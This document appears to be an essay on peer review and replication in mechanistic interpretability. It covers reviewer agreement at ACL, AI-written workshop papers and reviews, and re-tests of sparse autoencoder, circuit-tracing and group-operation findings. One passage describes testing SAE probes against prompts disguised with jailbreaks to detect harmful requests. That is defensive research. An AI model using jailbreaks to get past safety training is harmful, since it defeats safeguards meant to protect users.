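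Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out selected reviews that received no suggestions. The system classified 2,692 of these as already good enough, and for another 829 the suggestions failed automatic quality checks. Even if reviewers revised none of these, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the suggestions clearly had an effect.

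It is harder to tell how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites research showing that length sways people who judge reviews.

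In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the submission seemed to include results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more precise, but it may be no more important to the submission's conclusions.

The suggestions had little effect on whether papers were accepted. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. This is unsurprising, since the designers told the system to improve existing comments and not to raise new objections. The system also seldom challenged a reviewer's misunderstanding, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. The trial shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but it did not test whether AI helps reviewers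 find errors. A current model might be much better at that than one from June 2024.

### Agreement among ACL reviewers

ACL has published an unusually detailed account of its own reviewing. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), published in the conference proceedings, analyzes 12,606 reviews. ACL still ran most of the reviewing itself that year, and only 305 of the 4,864 submissions came through ACL Rolling Review (ARR).

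ACL's chairs measured agreement between reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.6. At ACL, alpha was 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement. The chairs found similar values for two other NLP conferences, EMNLP 2022 and EACL 2023, which had asked for a single overall score. Alpha compares individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS experiments compared the decisions of whole committees, so these figures can't show which conference is more consistent.

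The chairs had introduced separate scores for soundness and excitement partly because they hoped reviewers would agree more on a question with more objective criteria. The chairs reported some success. When they sorted scores into positive and negative, reviewers agreed on soundness for 77% of accepted papers and on excitement for 37%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because papers that reviewers think unsound are seldom accepted. Nearly all the soundness scores of accepted papers are therefore positive, and reviewers would often agree by chance. Across all papers, alpha for positive versus negative scores was 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement, so by that measure reviewers agreed no more about soundness than about excitement. Separate scores may still be useful because they show authors which of the two a reviewer objects to.

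Authors used a new reporting system to complain about 12.9% of the reviews. Their most common complaint was that the reviewer had dismissed the work with a stock phrase such as "not novel" or "too simple", and the next most common was that the reviewer lacked expertise. The 12.9% figure is a poor measure of bad reviewing. About 95% of the complaints were about reviews with at least one score of 3 or less out of 5, and the senior reviewers' comments suggested that many complaints were not fully justified. But some authors with good reason to complain may have withdrawn their papers instead.

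Discussion among reviewers is supposed to correct individual mistakes, but when area chairs opened discussions of 2,901 papers, no reviewer replied in more than a quarter of them. LessWrong authors whose posts get no comments have a similar problem, although ACL authors still have the original reviews.

According to the report, about a quarter of the papers submitted directly to ACL listed interpretability or model analysis as a contribution. ACL accepted 51.8% of these and 45.3% of the rest, counting both the main conference and Findings, its companion publication for sound papers that miss the main program. ACL reviewers evidently had no general prejudice against the subject. But the figures don't separate mechanistic interpretability (MI) from older kinds of analysis, and many MI researchers were sending their papers elsewhere, so the acceptance rates can't show how ACL would have treated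 the well-known circuits papers.

### Recognized authors and higher scores

In 2023, ACL still had an anonymity period that restricted signed preprints before and during review. Even so, authors disclosed preprints for 628 direct submissions (13.8%), and reviewers recognized 306 of those. In its summary of the report, ACL considered the rule effective in the limited sense that preprints were not very common.

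Rogers and colleagues estimated that reviewers who had seen a preprint had 1.75 times the odds of giving a higher soundness score, compared with reviewers who didn't know who the authors were, and that reviewers who had only guessed had 1.59 times the odds. The chairs took the second result as proof that reputation plays some part, since these reviewers had not reported seeing the work online.

That is likely but not certain. A reviewer who can guess the authors often works on the same subject and may like the paper for that reason. The chairs did not determine how much of the preprint effect came from bias toward famous names. They suggested that papers with preprints might be better to begin with, or might have improved through comments from early readers. If early comments raised the scores, that would be a reason to post first.

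Pranav and colleagues studied the same problem after ACL dropped the rule. The share of papers with early preprints had more than doubled by 2025, so reviewers had many more chances to learn who the authors were. The researchers analyzed 1,923 reviews from late 2023 to mid-2025. Reviewers scored papers from the 50 most productive institutions 3.47 out of 5 on average when they knew who the authors were, and 3.21 when they didn't.

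They express the size of this difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average with known authors − average with unknown authors) / standard deviation of the scores.

Pranav and colleagues report a d of 0.43, which means the gap of 0.26 points is a little under half a standard deviation, the typical distance of scores from their average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed bell curves, a random review by someone who knew the authors would be more favorable than a random review by someone who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing them made no difference. A gap of this size could decide a borderline case but would rarely get a bad paper accepted.

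The gaps at less productive institutions were 0.05 and 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A further test suggested that recognition helps the top institutions more than others. Similarly, 76% of the survey respondents agreed that preprints favor well-resourced institutions, though 47% thought preprinting had no effect on decisions about their own papers.

These results don't show that the anonymity period protected anyone, because the researchers didn't compare reviews written under the rule with reviews written without it. They also had reviews only of accepted papers whose authors and reviewers had agreed to share them, so the data exclude any paper that a prejudiced reviewer got rejected. The researchers argue that looking only at accepted papers keeps quality constant, but accepted papers vary a great deal in quality, and well-known groups may have written better ones.

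The same gaps make it hard to conclude that the rule failed. Pranav and colleagues correctly report finding no evidence that it protected underrepresented researchers, but they go beyond that finding when they state that it did not. The rule probably kept some names from reviewers, since early preprints increased sharply once it was gone. It remains unknown whether that led to fairer decisions.

Their abstract overstates another result. It says that knowing the authors lowers the quality of reviews, as well as raising scores for elite institutions. For the top 50 institutions, however, the average helpfulness rating fell only from 4.20 to 4.16, and the reviews were longer and less often vague. When reviewers knew the authors, they gave less concrete advice on papers from middle-ranked institutions, but their advice improved for the lowest-ranked group. These ratings came from language models,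 which the researchers consider less reliable than human experts. The paper had passed ACL review, so formal review does not always correct an abstract that overstates the paper's results.

### AI-written papers and reviews in mechanistic interpretability

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held alongside the large machine-learning conferences, received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. The share with a single author rose from 9% to 24% from 2024 to 2026, and in 2026 one person was first author of six submissions.

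The workshop's program chairs suspected that AI was writing many of these papers. They split each paper into chunks and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They flagged chunks that scored above 0.75 and used the share of flagged chunks as a measure of how much of the paper was AI-written. They did the same for the reviews.

In 2026 the chairs rejected 59 papers before review. They used the detector to find suspicious abstracts and another program to find invented references, and a chair read every paper that either program flagged. They rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications.

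Acceptance rates were much lower for heavily flagged papers. More than 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged, and rejected papers had the most flagged text. Reviewers may have disliked the style, or authors who leave the writing to AI may also check their experiments less carefully. The early rejections can't distinguish between these explanations, because those papers were selected partly on the detector's results.

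Reviewers were using AI too. In 2024 nearly all reviews appeared to be human-written. By 2026 half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout.

The chairs then looked at 24 heavily flagged papers that had each received at least one clearly AI-written review and one clearly human-written review. The AI-written reviews gave recommendations that were 1.38 points higher on average than the human reviews of the same paper, so the gap can't be explained by AI-written reviews going to better papers. But the sample is small, and reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who did may have been more lenient anyway. The comparison also can't show whether AI reviewers favor AI-written papers in particular or are generous to all papers.

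False alarms are probably not a serious problem for whole papers. NeurIPS, which ran the same detector on its 2026 position papers, cites audits that found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly identify fewer than one of 801 human-written papers as AI-written. Reviews are harder to classify because they contain only a few chunks. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how much AI-written text the detector misses.

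A more basic limit is that the detector measures only style. A researcher who did careful experiments and asked a chatbot to improve the English could get a high score, while someone who let an AI agent do all the research and then rewrote the text by hand could get a low one. The percentages are therefore at best indirect evidence about the quality of the research.

Even so, they weaken a common argument for formal review, that it guarantees every paper a reading by a qualified person. Roughly one in six reviews at this workshop in 2026 was written entirely by AI. The ICLR trial had used AI to prompt reviewers to improve reviews they had written themselves, whereas many of the workshop's reviewers seem to have had AI write the reviews for them.

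### How often reviewers catch errors

The most direct evidence on errors is a by-product of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The chairs planned to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers on those grounds, including one that a committee had recommended as a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, and NeurIPS accepted both on condition that the authors made changes.

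Six papers are a small part of the 203 on which the committees disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of those papers what had happened and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the paper was borderline. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So a second set of reviewers sometimes catches a serious mistake, but most disagreements were about how much a paper was worth. The experiment also can't measure how many errors both committees missed.

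None of these studies measured how often forum commenters or invited experts catch errors. The known successes, such as the harsher test that a co-author applied to the indirect-object circuit, come from work that had already attracted attention. Counting comments wouldn't reveal the rate, because a post without objections may be correct or may never have had a competent reader. A fair comparison would have specialists search random samples of forum posts and conference papers for mistakes, then check which mistakes commenters or reviewers had already found.

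## Whether findings held up when others repeated them

No one appears to have compared how often findings from blog-first research and peer-reviewed NLP papers hold up. The available evidence is a small set of well-known findings that other researchers tested again in different ways. Rerunning the original code on the same model checks whether the experiment produces the published numbers. Repeating the study on another model checks whether the result is specific to one network. Researchers who re-analyze a study can accept every measurement and still conclude that the original explanation was wrong. The cases below are repeats on other models or re-analyses, probably because successful reruns are less interesting to publish.

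### Two versions of the sparse autoencoder result

In autumn 2023, two teams reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could split a language model's activity into understandable features. Their papers are the closest thing to a matched pair of peer-reviewed and blog-first work. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September, and ICLR later accepted it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread on October 4.

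Both teams trained an SAE to rebuild a list of internal activations, x, as a sum of feature directions. Each direction is multiplied by a number cᵢ that says how active the feature is. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first part penalizes errors in the copy, the second penalizes using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. Cunningham and colleagues tried many values of α and found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide a model's activity into features.

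| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A one-layer transformer they trained themselves | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which anyone can download |
| Part of the model | A layer of 512 neurons | Mainly the list of numbers that every layer updates |
| Examples used to train an SAE | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million |
| Main comparisons | Neurons, and the same network with shuffled weights | The model's own dimensions, random directions and two older statistical methods |
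| Who judged the features | One author, without knowing which were neurons, and Claude | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Released material | Interactive pages on the features of 90 SAEs, and training advice | Code |

Cunningham and colleagues made tougher comparisons. They asked GPT-4 to describe each feature and GPT-3.5 to predict from the description where the feature would be active, then measured how well the predictions matched. SAE features did much better than the alternatives in early layers. By layer 4, however, an older method, independent component analysis, did about as well, which they would have missed if they had compared SAE features only with neurons. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage.

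Anthropic's team did more to check that its features came from the model's training. When the researchers shuffled the network's weights and trained an SAE on the result, they got features for single words and others they couldn't make sense of. They also trained a second network from a different random start. Features in the first network had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The human ratings are less convincing because one author did all of them. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

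Both teams reported that their SAEs lost information. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's copy, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. They warned against relying too heavily on that figure because the missing part could involve a very large number of rare features. When Cunningham and colleagues did the same in one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. They also had mixed success with layers of neurons, the kind Anthropic studied, where many of their features never became active.

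These admissions don't show that conference review makes authors more careful. Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint before ICLR could have reviewed it, and Bricken and colleagues were about equally frank without conference review. The ICLR paper was easier to repeat, though the web paper was easier to explore. One of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's team did accommodate outsiders in one way, by training its transformer on the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of the company's own data.

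Neel Nanda was the first outsider to repeat the work, and Anthropic published the results beneath its paper. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to hold, since a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were hardly ever active, and almost all of these detected the same direction in the model's activity. The direction appeared again when training began from other random starts, and Nanda couldn't work out what it meant. Nanda also found that an SAE often uses different patterns to detect a feature and to rebuild it, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had forced the two patterns to be identical.

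The two teams' findings agree, but they are not fully independent. Anthropic had invited Nanda to comment and thanked four of the five authors on Cunningham and colleagues' paper for detailed feedback. Both projects also built on Lee Sharkey's 2022 forum report. According to Bricken and colleagues, several researchers who later wrote the ICLR paper had first partly replicated that report in their own posts. ICLR's proceedings list the paper as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the same authors in a different order, so it is now cited under two names.

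### The method's later record

These early repeats supported the modest claim that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. Many researchers had hoped for much more. Cunningham and colleagues mentioned the dream of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it would not deceive anyone. If SAEs were making progress toward that goal, they should have had some practical use by 2025.

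Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They compared SAE features with a simple linear probe trained directly on the model's activity. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). They then used another 3,850 prompts, from different sources and with different jailbreaks, to see which detector handled unfamiliar material better.

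The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A detector using only one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features fit it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's copy of the activity also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent.

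SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data were formatted differently, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. The researchers cleaned up the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing the result of the comparison and other groups' disappointing attempts to use SAEs to detect concepts, remove knowledge and steer behavior.

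Another group followed up its own forum post from a few months earlier with *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, and described the new results as "substantially more negative". Detectors built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under the difficult conditions where the group had looked for an advantage.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the test did not measure what SAEs were supposed to do. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because a classifier limited to a few sensible concepts will not necessarily perform best on new data. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE's copy always contains less information than the original activity, so a detector built on it starts at a disadvantage. They also suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own representation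 of harm, which could differ slightly from the dataset's definition. In that case, predicting whether the model would refuse a request would be a fairer test.

A member of DeepMind's team replied that the team had based its decision on several failures, and that the size of the gap was a bad sign. Marks accepted that people who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts should change their minds. The two still disagreed about how much of the disappointment should count against SAEs rather than against interpretability in general.

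The 2025 results don't overturn the 2023 measurements, because a feature can be easier to describe than a neuron and still be a poor tool for catching harmful prompts. They do count against the larger hopes for the method, and equally against the web paper and the ICLR paper, since both used it. ICLR's reviewers could have checked the claim that features are easier to describe, but nobody could have settled in 2023 whether the larger hopes were justified.

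DeepMind's team had judged these results a poor fit for a paper, so without the forum other researchers might have learned about them late or not at all. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has continued anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites recent uses of SAEs in search, data filtering and making models refuse requests, as well as work on the method's limits.

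### Circuit tracing on a model outsiders cannot open

In 2025 Anthropic published two web papers on circuit tracing, which builds on the same idea. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using only a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to all later layers. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt. Error nodes in the graph mark whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

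The more striking of the two papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic sells access to this model but doesn't release its weights, so outsiders can send it prompts but cannot look at its features or switch them off. Only Anthropic can rerun the experiments. Publishing at a conference would not have changed this. Reviewers can request more detail, and ACL uses a checklist to ask authors how someone could repeat their work, but neither gives readers access to a closed model.

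Other researchers could try the method on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, report the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. The method again produced mostly sensible graphs, with some pieces missing and some parts that nobody could interpret. For instance, given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's small open model Gemma 2 first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also showed shortcuts leading directly from Dallas to Austin.

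The joint report acknowledges the method's limits. It describes the mechanisms in small models as often less exciting than those in Haiku. In many graphs, error nodes were so common that they hid the important circuits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

For addition, the attribution graphs showed features resembling entries in a lookup table, one for each kind of input. Other researchers have evidence that language models instead arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A transcoder can produce the right output for every prompt and still misrepresent the model's method, because its training rewards accurate outputs and few active features but does not reward preserving the helix.

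This is a partial replication, and some parts are more independent than others. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen led the original papers and also contributed to the joint report, and participants in an Anthropic fellowship program built one of the main software libraries. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions, which is better evidence that the method doesn't depend on a detail of Anthropic's code. But results on open models only show that circuit tracing can work elsewhere, and can't confirm what Anthropic found in Haiku.

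### A test against a known mechanism

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried circuit tracing on a task where researchers already had an explanation to compare with. Hanna and colleagues had studied by hand how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 11. They found neurons that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones, with a dividing line that moves with the first year. Their circuit had also served as a test for ACDC.

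In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They drew a graph for the 1711 sentence, picked out the most influential features, and measured how much each one raises or lowers the score of every possible year. For feature f and year t, they calculated

a_f (d₁ + d₂ + …) · u_t,

where a_f is the feature's activity, the d's are the vectors it adds in its own layer and each later one, and u_t is the direction from which the model reads the score for t.

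The transcoder found relevant features without the earlier study's laborious experiments. The most influential feature promoted late years and suppressed those up to about 12, which is right for a war that began in 1711. But it did nearly the same whatever the first year was, so it would promote 62 even if the first year was 90. Other features were extremely narrow. One mattered only when the first year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11.

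Several features seemed to have little to do with the task. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another ranked 14th of 137 in influence but promoted early years, the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire concluded that the method can find meaningful structure, though it gave a messier picture than the earlier study. Some of the mess may come from Goodfire choosing its features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many. The formula also leaves out each feature's effects through other features. The earlier explanation was incomplete, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the transcoder was wrong. GPT-2 small is open, so anyone can test either account.

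### Two reviewed papers with different explanations

Peer-reviewed papers have also conflicted, even on networks small enough to examine completely. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* appeared at ICML in 2023. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the same conference a year later, used the same setup and concluded that the network worked differently.

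Both teams trained small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The network receives two reorderings of five items and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible reorderings form a mathematical structure called a group.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for reordering a, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

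tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal and c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because c⁻¹ then exactly undoes the combination of a and b.

Stander and colleagues thought that each neuron instead checks a simple fact about the combined reordering, such as whether the item in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first reordering moves that item from place 5 to some middle place, and the second moves an item from some middle place to place 1. The item from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if both middle places are the same. Suppose the network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value of one middle place from that of the other. The difference is zero exactly when the places match. With five places there are 25 such yes-or-no questions, and their answers together identify the combined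 reordering. The reorderings that share a fact of this kind form a coset, hence the paper's title.

The teams disagreed because much of the evidence fit both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the network's scores rise and fall with the formula above. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared facts can produce the same pattern without matrix multiplication. They looked for the multiplication and found it only in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number. They also tested their explanation's predictions by altering 128 trained networks. Flipping the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to zero, as predicted, and flipping the signs of both inputs' values left it perfect.

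The dispute was friendly. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offense.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in the individual neurons of all the networks they examined, so each team had been partly right. Both teams had missed how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap around, and uses a neuron for every ordered pair of them.

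This also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had noticed in the first paper. The more common kind needs five vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs ten vectors, and so 10² = 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network must be. They built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which it scored the right answer above any other. They then calculated the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the ideal ones. Where the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. The share of inputs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a good explanation should make it faster to calculate than trying all 14,400 pairs of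 reorderings.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and their own method took 0.75 seconds. Their method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no useful guarantee for about half. The method they derived from Stander and colleagues' coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues conceded that this is weak evidence against the coset explanation, since the proof they built from it may have been too pessimistic. They also claimed to understand only about half of their own networks.

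In their most worrying result, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had convinced Stander and colleagues, this time on a network that couldn't have been working by cosets. The results pointed in the same direction. Such an intervention can therefore refute a wrong explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Much of the research on circuits in language models depends on interventions of this kind.

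ICML's reviewers accepted both papers, including the one in which Stander and colleagues claimed to have "completely" reverse engineered the networks. It would be harsh to blame the reviewers, because finding the missing structure took another research project. The third preprint appeared about 20 months after the first. Both papers' measurements held up, and the third team could rely on them while rejecting each explanation as incomplete.

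### Published circuits under new tests

Tests of circuits in language models have also had mixed results. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Shi and colleagues tested whether each of six circuits from the literature preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior depends on it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model did well, so the tests could be passed. Those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

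The indirect-object circuit has also had mixed results. It lost at least half of its effect in Variengien's stricter re-test, but did better on altered prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as ruling out the repeated name, a procedure that should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit reused all its components on the altered prompts, added some connections, and succeeded even where that procedure should have failed. The list of components held up better than the account of what they do, as in the dispute over group operations.

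### Single neurons reconsidered

Two recent web essays question whether individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, the assumption that made SAEs seem necessary. Bricken and colleagues started from that assumption, and their one-layer model had a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of Distill's hiatus announcement who now works at Goodfire, argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In November Anthropic researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

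These findings may be compatible with the 2023 measurements. A neuron could respond to Korean in one text and citations in another without ever contributing both at once. Bricken and colleagues also studied a tiny network whose 512 neurons had to cover every subject. Those neurons could not have negative activity, so counting positive and negative activity separately would have changed nothing. In a larger model, each neuron may have to cover fewer subjects. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same definition of a "main job" to both kinds of model.

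If the essays are right, the field spent several years building tools for a problem that was smaller than it seemed. Peer review did not prevent this, since ICLR accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which started from the same view of neurons. But the essays are only weeks old and need the same outside testing as the claims they challenge.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate for either way of publishing requires knowing how many of its findings researchers have re-tested and how they chose them. Researchers tend to re-test famous results or ones they already doubt. Suppose 20% of web findings and 20% of conference papers are wrong. If skeptics pick ten suspicious-looking web findings and ten papers at random, they might find six errors in the first group and two in the second. Web findings would then appear to be wrong three times as often, even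 though the true rates are equal.

Many findings, including the SAE work, can't be classed as only blog-first or only peer-reviewed. The reviewed papers in this comparison mostly went to general machine-learning conferences, so even a reliable failure rate for them would be weak evidence about ACL papers.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, but they disappointed people who wanted a complete list of a model's concepts. Chughtai and colleagues correctly described a pattern in individual neurons but explained it incompletely. Whether their paper held up or failed depends on whether the measurement or the explanation counts as the finding.

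## What each side said about the other's standards of evidence

People who disagree about whether a finding held up often disagree about what evidence it needed. NLP researchers and other academics accused mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers of leaving out comparisons, cherry-picking examples and studying toy problems. MI researchers replied that a young science needs careful description more than scores, and that older tools had also misled people. Both sides made these arguments mainly on social media, on forums and in essays, and several of the harshest critics don't clearly belong to either community.

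### Comparisons with earlier methods

In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed a new paper on interpreting and controlling language models but complained that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote his complaint and shorter ones from other NLP researchers, who called particular mechanistic interpretability results old or joked that the field was reinventing probing.

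Belinkov's complaint about missing citations was about evidence as well as credit. The earlier work included better baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat. Authors who leave out the best existing method can't show that theirs is an improvement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have looked much better if they had compared SAE features only with neurons.

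However, the paper Belinkov criticized was written by a group including Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, who study patterns of activity across many neurons, and it was not a circuits paper. Hendrycks is also a prominent opponent of MI. Saphra and Wiegreffe can count the paper as MI because they classify research by the community its authors belong to, but Belinkov's complaint is weak evidence that circuits researchers in particular skipped comparisons.

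Saphra and Wiegreffe also partly defend MI, arguing that earlier NLP work described attention heads one at a time, whereas the induction-head report explained how a pair of heads works together. They add that MI researchers more often confirm their claims about attention heads with causal experiments. A better experiment on an old idea can be a contribution, but readers can judge how much better it is only if the authors also run the older method.

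Where researchers publish probably affects how often they omit comparisons with the probing literature. A reviewer for ACL's interpretability track is likely to know that literature and can ask for a comparison. Forum readers who entered the field from outside NLP are less likely to notice that one is missing. Nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Control tasks for probes

NLP researchers knew about missing baselines partly because their own field had neglected them. Much of the early work relied on small classifiers called probes. A probe might identify each word's part of speech correctly 95% of the time even if the model hasn't learned about nouns and verbs. The model's internal activity might only indicate which word it is reading, and the probe might have memorized that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb.

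In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this problem. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might always get label 7 and "eat" label 2, whatever the sentence.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these labels.
3. Calculate the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

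The model can't have learned the random labels, because the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe that predicts them well must have memorized them during its own training. The numbers below are invented.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Simple linear probe | 93% | 65% | 28 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but its result is weaker evidence about the model because it does nearly as well on meaningless labels. This low selectivity makes the probe poor evidence that the model represents grammar, though the model may still do so.

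NLP researchers found other problems with their own methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. By 2019 NLP researchers, including Wiegreffe, were debating how far attention patterns explain a model's answers. MI researchers were right that people had read too much into probes and attention maps, but NLP researchers had already made the same criticisms.

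Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old objections also apply to linear probes and SAEs in MI, including a lack of evidence that the model uses the information these methods find. Some MI researchers did use similar controls. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained an SAE on a network with shuffled weights to see what their method would find in a network that had learned nothing.

Peer review has a mixed record on control tasks. Reviewers had accepted NLP probing studies since 2016, about three years before this control existed. But a peer-reviewed paper at EMNLP also introduced the correction.

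### Hand-picked examples and toy problems

In a 2023 series of forum posts on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper accused AI-safety researchers of insularity, redundant work and unproductive research on toy problems. Casper also objected to their use of hand-picked examples, including in feature visualization, where researchers generate an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Casper compared the attractive images at the top of a well-known Distill article with random ones from a public collection, and found the random ones much harder to interpret.

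Casper objected to papers whose whole argument consists of flattering examples, though he accepted a few as illustrations and admitted to choosing such examples himself. A large network has so many neurons and connections that anyone who looks at enough of them will find some that fit a good story. In a famous neuroscience demonstration of this problem from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had used a standard analysis of the time, testing a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

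One reader defended feature visualization, arguing that real images that excite a neuron may have several things in common, and that a generated image can help show which of these the neuron detects. Casper agreed that the technique was a useful supplement but wanted researchers to test it on a task. In one such test, people predicted a neuron's responses better from real images than from generated ones.

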